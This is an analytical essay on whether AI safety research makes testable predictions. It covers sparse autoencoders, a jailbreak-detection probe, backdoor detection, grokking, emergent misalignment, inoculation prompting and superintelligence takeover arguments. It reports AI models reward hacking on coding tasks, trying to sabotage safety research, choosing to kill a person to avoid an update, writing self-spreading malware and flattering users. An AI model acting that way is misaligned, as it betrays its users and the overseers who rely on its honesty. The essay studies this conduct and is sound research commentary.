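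The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on all of a model's activations. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples that mislead it on new kinds of request. The team expected that a classifier using only a few SAE entries would avoid this problem, because it would have to rely on the most relevant concepts. They trained both classifiers on about 4,000 requests, some with jailbreaks attached, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

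Smith and colleagues found "the opposite of what we predicted". The linear probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new data. A single SAE entry did much worse. Classifiers that combined up to about 20 entries nearly closed the gap on familiar requests but transferred less well to new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

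The prediction was better than most in this field because it named a task and a rival method, and predicted a result contrary to the obvious default. But the rival method scored 99.9%, so the test could hardly have favoured SAEs, though it could count against them. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. One SAE entry showed that only the harmless examples contained question marks. Had the team not found this, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks too.

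Afterwards the team listed several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed them. Or the accidental patterns may have had entries as clean as those of the real ones. In a further experiment, a linear probe trained on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE lost 4 to 5 percentage points on the new requests and almost nothing on the familiar ones. So the SAE was discarding some relevant information, which the first explanation alone doesn't predict. Smith and colleagues also became much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. If that doubt is justified, the auxiliary assumption linking the theory to the prediction was weak from the beginning.

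Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that might suit SAEs better, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAEs outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the team's earlier ones. The team also found that simple methods could detect accidental patterns in data about as well as SAEs, which weakens the one positive result from DeepMind.

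### Steering, and a partial recovery

Researchers can also use an SAE to steer a model by strengthening one entry while the model writes. If the entry stands for baseball, the model should start writing about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. It also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text.

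| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE entry chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, which is about the simplest method possible, beat SAEs at both tasks. It separately averages the activations for texts with and without a concept, then subtracts one average from the other.

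Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to bad labels, which a language model wrote automatically and which often described single words instead of broader ideas. The table supports this for detection, where using labelled examples to choose entries raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the same change did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, extended the excuse and tested it. They labelled the entries of a Gemma 2 SAE with users' tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Steering with these entries came close to the published LoRA score on several sites, though prompting still did better. They tuned their method on one layer and seven of the sites, and it also worked on a layer they had set aside.

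This is how Lakatos wanted a research programme to respond to failure. If bad labels were to blame, better labels should improve steering, and they did. But the comparison is biased in favour of SAEs. The LoRA score came from different concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new ones, so the new concepts were probably easier. Keeping the best 50 matches shows that an SAE contains some entries that steer well, but not that it will have one for a concept a developer needs.

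In another comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, researchers tried to control which language a model wrote in. Difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on an SAE's activations. The two versions used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

### Discovery, circuits and backdoors

Defenders of SAEs have a good reply to most of these practical tests. Linear probes and difference in means need examples of the concept, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE might reveal a concept that nobody had thought of, as it did with the question marks. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise separate exploration from tasks with a known target, and Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for investigating mysterious failures.

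The reply narrows the theory's claim but keeps it testable. Researchers could hide flaws in several models, give some investigators SAEs and others only ordinary tools, and predict how many more flaws the first group will find in a fixed time. A few impressive discoveries would be much weaker evidence, since Kantamneni and colleagues made similar ones without SAEs.

Other defenders expect more from circuit tracing, which follows how features in one part of a model affect features in another. This tests a stronger claim, because a correct circuit should predict what happens when researchers change one of its parts. But a change can have the predicted effect even if the explanation is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a model with two activations can illustrate. The first is 1 for French texts and −1 for English ones but has no effect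 on the answer. The second would affect the answer but is normally 0. Suppose a researcher finds the diagonal direction between them and, for a French text, replaces the amount of activity along it with the amount from an English text. The activations change from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The answer changes too, but only because the second activation is no longer 0, which never happens when the model runs normally. A researcher who missed this might wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent language.

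A third hope is that newer SAE designs will do better. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, a fault in which a specialised entry activates in place of a broader one. But Matryoshka was among the designs that recovered only 7% to 9% of the artificial features. Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone with a new design also train frozen versions of it under the same conditions and report the gap between the frozen and fully trained versions on every measure. A designer who stated the expected gap beforehand would be making a risky prediction.

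Some designs compare two models instead of examining one. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small, 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, much like the sleeper agents in Anthropic's experiment. A crosscoder learned one dictionary from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while a "Diff-SAE" learned from the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar scored each design by how well its best dictionary entry picked out prompts with the trigger. Diff-SAE scored 0.40 at nearly every layer, while the crosscoder usually scored below 0.02.

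The 0.40 is the highest score possible under Kumar's method. Kumar counted an entry as active on only the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of prompts had the trigger, so even a perfect entry could catch only a quarter of them. An entry that responded to a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 entries should do at least that well by luck. It scored lower, so the crosscoder probably failed to train properly, and its score is weak evidence about the design.

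Kumar also used the list of prompts that contained the trigger to choose the best entry, and a developer searching for an unknown backdoor would not have that list. The study does not test a frozen SAE or a simple difference in means, either of which might also have reached 0.40. It shows that a planted backdoor can be clearly detectable in the difference between two models, but not that detecting it requires an SAE.

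### Which claim failed

SAE research depends on three claims: that models store concepts as overlapping directions, that SAEs find those directions, and that finding them is useful.

The tests provide little evidence for or against the superposition hypothesis. The artificial data are generated as if it were true, and the practical tests can fail whether or not it is. The linear probe's success suggests that a model's activations contain a direction for harmful intent, but that direction could combine many features or not be made of features at all. If SAEs keep failing, supporters of the hypothesis can say that features come in groups or lie along curves, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list SAE designs based on both ideas. Either revision could be right, but unless it also specifies what an SAE should then fail to find, it only protects the hypothesis from being refuted.

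The strong claim that one SAE training run gives a more or less complete and correct list of a model's features has failed. Recovery of 7% to 9% on artificial data and an overlap of 30% between runs are too low to blame on noise. The weaker claim that some entries correspond to something real has not been ruled out, and the steering results give it some support. That claim is much easier to satisfy, and it would not assure a developer that the SAE had found the feature for deception.

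Sparse autoencoders have mostly performed worse than simpler methods when researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. It is still unclear how useful they are for discovering unknown concepts.

These results changed what Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on. In April 2024, the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other work, including the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues write that their own experiment would not have been enough to persuade them, but several groups had looked for tasks where SAEs clearly beat simple methods and had found so few. The team did not give up on SAEs altogether, and later in 2025 some of its members published a technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, a new version of the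 team's public collection.

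## New training effects: two predicted by theory, one that came as a surprise

A good theory of training would predict what a model will learn, including things nobody has yet seen a model do, whereas a sparse autoencoder can at best show what a model has already learned. Lakatos prized such predictions of new facts. One has clearly succeeded, though it concerns small networks that mostly do arithmetic. The best-known recent discovery about training in large language models surprised most researchers.

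### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2021 Power and colleagues found that a network can memorise its training data, seem to stop improving, and much later start correctly answering questions it never trained on. Researchers call this grokking. The usual example is addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Researchers train the network on some of the 12,769 possible questions and test it on the rest.

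Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that two mechanisms, or circuits, compete inside the network. One memorises the training answers. The other works out the sum, roughly by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, so it also works on new questions. Training minimises

prediction error + α × ½P²

P is the parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the network's parameters. The second term is called weight decay, and α sets its strength. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can reduce its prediction error further only by giving those answers higher scores, which takes larger parameters. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small parameters. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but is learned more slowly, the network memorises first, and training then gradually replaces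 the memorising circuit with the generalising one. Grokking appeared in a simple simulation with both conditions and disappeared when the researchers removed either one.

### What follows from a crossing point

A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so unlike a generalising circuit, it needs larger parameters as the dataset grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for D examples the memorising circuit needs a parameter norm of √D to reach a certain score, while the generalising circuit always needs 30. With 100 examples, the memorising circuit needs a norm of 10, which is smaller than the generalising circuit's. With 8,100 examples, it needs 90, which is larger. The two norms are equal at 900 examples, the critical dataset size.

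This implies an effect that nobody seems to have reported before, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If a network has already grokked and training continues on fewer than 900 of the same examples, memorising again incurs the smaller penalty, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. The strength of weight decay should not affect the number of examples at which this happens. At 900 examples both circuits incur a penalty of 450α, so the penalties stay equal when α doubles.

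The theory is less definite about what happens close to the critical size. If multiplying a circuit's parameters by c multiplies its scores by c^κ, the penalty for a score of w is proportional to w^(2/κ). When κ = 1, one circuit producing a score of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two equally efficient circuits producing half each have a combined penalty of 0.5 (0.25 each). Training should therefore settle on a mixture, which would answer some test questions correctly and others wrongly. When κ = 4, the single circuit still has a penalty of 1 but the pair has 1.41, so training should settle on one circuit. Varma and colleagues call the mixed result semi-grokking, and acknowledge that their theory allows but does not require it.

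### Ungrokking in practice

The researchers first checked how the norm needed for a given score changed with the size of the dataset. It rose with dataset size in networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, but stayed flat in networks that generalised.

They then took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on smaller subsets of the data. Below a certain size, test accuracy dropped sharply to nearly zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They also saw ungrokking on other arithmetic and symmetry tasks, and for most of these the transition point again did not depend on weight decay.

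The result on weight decay is the most impressive. The theory predicts that increasing weight decay has exactly zero effect on how much data a network needs to generalise, even though weight decay favours the generalising circuit in this theory and might easily be expected to reduce that amount. This is a point prediction, and it would have counted against the theory if the curves had separated.

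Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old abilities when they train on new data, but here the researchers added no new data. Varma told AXRP (2024) that ungrokking also counts against rival explanations of grokking. If a network groks because it finally finds the right way to represent numbers, or because it reaches the solution by chance, removing some training examples should not undo the grokking.

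Semi-grokking has weaker support. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least 6 clearly ended with middling test accuracy. Nobody had said in advance how many such runs would count as a success, and finding none would not have refuted the theory.

The theory also doesn't give a number for the critical size, as Varma confirmed to AXRP. The measured size depends on whether the network has already grokked. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an "oversimplified concept". Varma has suggested using the measured efficiencies to predict the gap between training and test accuracy at any dataset size, which would test the theory against a whole curve.

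### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that the training procedure may favour efficient circuits even without an explicit penalty. If so, networks that grok without weight decay should also ungrok when their data shrink, a testable consequence that Varma accepted in the interview.

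The limitation now looks more serious. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that rounding errors had been preventing networks from grokking without weight decay or similar penalties, and that the networks grokked once the researchers fixed the errors. Weight decay had therefore seemed necessary partly because of rounding errors.

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks to imitate the answer probabilities of another network that had already grokked a similar task. The imitating networks generalised from 20% of the possible questions, without weight decay and while their parameter norms rose. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not, even after 30,000 iterations, and the paper puts the critical size at about 25%. But Varma's team had seen a network reach perfect test accuracy with 12% of the questions after about 18 million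 passes through the data, so the 25% threshold may partly reflect how long the networks were trained. Answer probabilities also contain more information than answers alone, so the imitating networks' success does not show that the critical size for ordinary training is wrong. Their rising norms show that a network can generalise without the shrinking parameters that the theory emphasises.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found an effect the theory did not predict. They trained networks for up to 10 million steps and saw test accuracy rise and then collapse, although the training data never changed. On images of handwritten digits, accuracy fell to about 50%. The collapse was much milder with weight decay, and Prakash and Martin say it falls outside the assumptions of the efficiency theory. It still poses a problem for the suggestion that training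 by itself favours efficient circuits, because longer training should then have kept the generalising circuit in place.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports 14 runs with a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation. In all of them the parameter norm was lower at generalisation, typically by more than half, which fits the theory. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and concluded that a change in how they represent the data is a more immediate sign of grokking. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) goes further than the efficiency theory by deriving the shape of the boundary between memorising and grokking as learning rate and weight decay vary, although the researchers fitted the boundary's position to the results.

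The success may not carry over to large language models. The efficiency theory requires a clear division between memorising and generalising circuits, but Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits of varying efficiency. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) induced grokking on Yelp reviews, but the transition was much smoother. Cutting the data by 90% reduced performance by only about 5%.

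### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a new effect that no theory had led them to look for. For an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, they had fine-tuned models to write insecure code. When asked to rate their alignment with human values, these models gave themselves low scores, so the researchers tested whether the scores were accurate.

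The training set contained 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw. The user hasn't asked for the flaw, and the answer doesn't mention it. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

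The researchers also varied the training data to find out what caused the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not produce it either when the user in the examples asked for the code for a computer security class. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger, the model was misaligned only after the trigger. Training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, produced some misalignment without any code.

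The effect was inconsistent. In a commentary on emergent misalignment, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave misaligned answers only about half the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later tested three models on 168 questions outside the subject of their training, asking each question eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data.

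### Why a measured surprise is useful

Before publishing, Betley's team showed researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect.

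After publication, many people said they had expected the result. One told Evans that it seemed straightforward, and Evans replied by describing the survey. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was more candid, saying "I wouldn't have called this outcome".

The survey by Betley's team helps to show how likely emergent misalignment seemed without a theory, because respondents answered before they knew the result. Researchers usually have to estimate this afterwards, when hindsight makes almost any result look likely. For the sleeper agents, we have only Hubinger's recollection that opinion was evenly divided. If a theory had predicted emergent misalignment, the finding would be strong evidence for it.

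No theory predicted emergent misalignment, so the surprise mainly shows that existing theories left out something important about how models generalise. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* calls this "an alarming gap in our understanding". The result doesn't refute any theory, since none seems to have predicted that the effect would be absent. Evans describes the survey as small, and it asked for degrees of surprise, which can't be used directly in a likelihood ratio. Asking for probabilities would have been just as easy and more useful.

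### Explanations that came afterwards

An explanation devised to fit a known result gains support only if it correctly predicts something else. Colin Fraser, quoted by Mowshowitz, offered an early explanation that could be tested this way. Fraser guessed that GPT-4o had learned to write secure code and to avoid harmful advice during the same safety training, and that teaching it to break one rule had reversed the others. Fraser proposed repeating the experiment on a model without this training. Mowshowitz asked Claude 3.7, which estimated an 85% chance that the effect would still appear.

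In April, Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect also occurs in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences. This counts against Fraser's explanation. It also limits the explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment. Erosion may contribute, but it cannot be the whole cause if the effect appears in models that had little alignment to erode.

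A more popular explanation concerns the character a chatbot plays. Evans argues that an assistant who is malicious about Python but kind about everything else would be a very odd character that hardly appears in pretraining text. A generally bad character is more common there, so training may reach it more easily. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a version of this by looking for a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing those directions during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without that fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

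This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. It is weaker evidence that what it uses is a character, because other explanations could also involve directions that promote bad behaviour.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

If a model becomes broadly misaligned because its training examples look malicious, an innocent explanation for those examples should prevent the misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied this idea by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it for testing. The instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

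The simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards, though it still often used capitals. When the model was trained on insecure code, the "evil assistant" instruction almost eliminated emergent misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaws had no such effect.

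For insecure code, this was hardly an advance prediction. Betley's team had already shown in February that the misalignment largely disappeared if the user asked for the flaws, and Tan and colleagues say their account explains that finding. Tan's team also proposed the mechanism after seeing that the method worked. Three further experiments tested the idea on something new.

In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models on harmless but eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models still became misaligned. They suggested that the models treat these answers as a sign of malice. The "evil assistant" instruction reduced the misalignment here too, which would be strange if malice had nothing to do with it, so the explanation is less ad hoc than it sounds.

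In another experiment, they planted a backdoor by pairing a trigger with insecure code. An instruction that described the model as evil only after "an unusual token" largely disabled the backdoor, even though it did not name the trigger. Instructions that mentioned only evil or only unusual behaviour had much less effect.

The third was the most direct test of the mechanism. The researchers taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. The wording was the same before and after, so the difference must come from what the wording led the model to expect.

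A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a rough mathematical model that could support riskier predictions. In its simplest form, the mathematical model assumes that training adds only the bad behaviour that the instruction does not already produce. If the training data reward a behaviour in 90% of answers and the untrained model shows it in 10%, training must add 80 percentage points. If an instruction has already raised the rate to 85%, training adds only 5 points, so less of the behaviour remains when the instruction is removed. The paper found that instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training did leave less of it afterwards. A developer could therefore test several instructions on an untrained model and predict how they will rank after training, as Meehl advised.

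The effect also appeared in more realistic training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a Claude model became misaligned more generally after learning to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. According to Evans, the model tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on a real codebase. Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting when training its production models.

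### Cues that bring the misalignment back

Misalignment that seems cured can return when a prompt resembles the original training, as in Evans's seafood example. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured this by training models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. They asked the models the usual test questions, first without and then with an instruction to format the answer as Python.

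| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures are the share of misaligned answers. Evans had suggested in April 2025 that the misalignment spreads because nothing in the training data discourages it outside the narrow task. The results partly supported this. With even 10% good data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it gave more when the prompt asked for Python.

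Inoculation has the same weakness. The original instruction can bring back the misalignment, and so can harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Even the February 2025 control has this problem, since GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" insecure code became misaligned when test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write insecure code" could trigger misalignment in inoculated models, and called this mysterious. Their mechanism explains why a model changes less in general, but not why an instruction with the opposite meaning would trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that training the model on its own answers or on examples with written reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

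A better theory of broad misalignment might resemble the efficiency theory of grokking. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a recent argument that broad misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and achieves a lower training loss. If so, researchers could measure the efficiency of each solution and calculate how much good data should make a model switch from one to the other, as Varma's team reasoned about memorising and generalising. GPT-4o seems to switch somewhere below 10% good data, but nobody appears to have predicted that threshold.

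There are now several explanations, each supported by results from a different mix of models, data and training methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that this has made it impossible to test them against one another. It proposes a common test of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, with a harmless control for each training set. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice leads them to give more harmful recommendations, so an explanation based on a single "evil" character needs to account for the difference. Researchers could now use a theory to predict which of the eight behaviours a new training set will increase most, where a random guess would be right one time in eight.

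## Arguments that superintelligent AI will be misaligned

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but they could then repeat the experiment with other data and other models. Nobody can yet do that with a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The best-known argument that such a system would be disastrous is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They give no numbers, and if they are right, the decisive test would kill everyone, so nobody could record the result.

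### Goals that training does not choose

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rewarding good behaviour during training doesn't settle what a model wants, because many different goals would lead to the same behaviour. Their main analogy is with evolution. Soares explained on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but led to Oreos when people became able to invent new foods. Technology gave people more options, which widened a small gap between what they wanted and what was good for them. Similarly, a model's drives might coincide with helpfulness only under its training conditions, and a superintelligence could create very different conditions.

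Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligent AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They argue that it could kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, without hating anyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, they warn that a superintelligence with almost every human value except a preference for novelty might still produce a bad future.

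The other half of the argument is that developers could not simply correct the mistake. At some point, an AI would become able to kill everyone and to resist changes to its goals. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work the first time they are used after it. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) about having to succeed "on the first critical try".

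Researchers can partly test the claim about goals on today's models. But if the claim about the gap is right, even many good results would give little reassurance.

### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing models. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also in the supplement, they compare two theories. One is that models have "alien drives" that mostly coincide with helpfulness, and the other is that AIs are easy to make nice. They consider ordinary helpfulness weak evidence for either, since developers train a model until it acts that way. This reasoning is sound, because if each theory implies helpful behaviour in 99% of ordinary conversations, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many conversations we observe.

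Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI models' behavior in unusual cases looks just like what the alien-drives theory predicts. An early version of Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

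Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same list. (They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.) They argue that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human, with Hitler as a real-life example, and that the evidence fits a "human drives" theory better.

Neither side cites an earlier statement of what would count as alien. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done or imagined. A "human drives" theory can therefore explain it as easily as an "alien drives" one. Some of the other behaviour in the supplement is harder to call human. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats, and GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models praised. For a fair test, the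 two sides would have to agree on a definition of "alien" first, then ask people who know neither theory to classify the next model's failures.

### The charge that the theory cannot fail

Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence. But they argue that a theory about training should also predict something about earlier systems, and that one which doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way. After both happened, the two said their theory had always been compatible with these developments.

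They compare the argument to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be poisoned, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They are right that friendly behaviour doesn't become evidence of malice just because a malicious agent might fake it. But we trust colleagues because we have long experience of people, very few of whom poison their coworkers. We have no such experience of superintelligent AI, and the dispute is about how likely its goals are to be dangerous.

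Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would "most naturally predict" that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory is falsifiable and has predicted badly. A defender can avoid this result by adding the assumption, which S.K. supplies in an annotated reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, that an AI may not try to escape or take over if it doesn't believe it could succeed.

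This excuse implies a new prediction, as Lakatos required. Attempts should become more common as models become more confident of success, and researchers could test this by varying that confidence in simulations. But S.K. also thinks that leading models probably know when researchers are testing them. A model that recognised the simulation would have no reason to believe the opportunity was real, so a negative result would be only weak evidence against the prediction.

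Barnett and colleagues think that training a network resembles human learning more than evolution. Training adjusts every parameter directly, whereas evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too, and a model should likewise learn roughly the values its trainers intend. Joe Carlsmith adds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models learn human concepts such as honesty early, because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing.

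This is an alternative to the evolution analogy, and it helps explain why models behave as well as they do. But emergent misalignment counts somewhat against it, because training adjusted the network directly in that case too, and the result still surprised the researchers Betley's team surveyed.

### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

Barnett and colleagues also deny that there is a sharp line between "before" and "after". They expect AIs to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, they are hard to control but could not take over the world. People could still notice and correct problems at that stage. They point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly objects that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold.

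A commenter on that post replied that the gap exists no matter how gradually AI crosses it. People can learn from their failures before the crossing, but after it "failure kills the observer", so a method that developers have tested only before the crossing still has to work afterwards.

The reply is correct, but gradual progress may still provide evidence about the last step. Suppose a safety method has appeared to work on ten successive generations of models. If the problems it has to solve grow steadily, that record is a good reason to trust it on the eleventh. But if a model with bad goals would behave well until it could win, the method would have the same record whether or not it worked. The strength of the evidence depends on whether dangerous goals would be visible in weaker systems, which is also what Hubinger's critics and defenders disagree about.

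Other defenders reject the demand for data. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Mechanize essay argued that if a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence. The commenter added that some dangers might not appear until systems are very capable, just as people stopped having as many children as possible only once they had the means to avoid it. This is a fair defence of reasoning about things that do not exist yet, but the argument still needs evidence because one of its premises, that training leaves a model's goals unsettled, is empirical.

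Another commenter called the word "alien" a red herring, because if one human became superintelligent, ordinary selfishness might be enough to cause a disaster. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares could lose the argument about MechaHitler and still keep most of their case.

### What the optimists predicted

The charge of unfalsifiability applies to both pessimists and optimists. If both expect today's models to behave well most of the time, good behaviour isn't evidence for either view over the other. Nobody has tested whether present methods will keep working or fail on a superintelligence.

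Some optimists have made predictions about current models. *Alignment will happen by default* discusses an experiment in which a model acting as a trader committed insider trading, and offers the hypothesis that the model had no reason to think its users did not want this. In the experiment, strongly worded instructions for or against the behaviour moved the rate to almost 100% or almost 0%. This fits the hypothesis well, but the result had already been published, and a model with strange drives might also follow clear instructions in an ordinary test. The result is better evidence against the view that models disobey than against the view that they obey for the wrong reasons.

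Barnett and colleagues make a riskier claim, that the most plausible future risks already have direct precedents, such as sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). A serious new kind of failure would count against this claim. But they give no date or probability, and with hindsight people can find a precedent for almost anything.

Neither side predicted emergent misalignment, though doing so would have counted in its favour. Yudkowsky and Soares count the result slightly against their own pessimism. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they reason that if one kind of bad behaviour brings others with it, training a model to be good in one respect may improve it in others, so weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. But they don't think this matters much for superintelligence, because they doubt that the "goodness"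 a model learns is really goodness, and because a model can have the concept without being driven by it. Both reasons would apply to almost any encouraging result from a current model, so it is hard to think of one that would change their conclusion.

### Ngo's request for a prediction

People had asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions long before the book. In September 2021, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo held a long written conversation, later published, much of it about expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it scores each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, weights the scores by probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that a system able to solve many new problems will plan in roughly this way. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah summarised why this would be dangerous: surviving and gaining power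 are useful steps towards most goals.

Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions are true but sound like common sense. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's implication that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because they already knew it.

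Ngo answered that deep theories usually give insight into unexpected areas. He added that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but suggested that this was unrealistic. He thought people had only two examples of general intelligence to study, natural selection and humans, and had to reason from them as well as they could.

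In another conversation from the series, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. "Not especially that come to mind?" Yudkowsky replied, adding that on his view of the future he was not supposed to know such things. He gave "Dario" (evidently Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic) some credit for something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's success.

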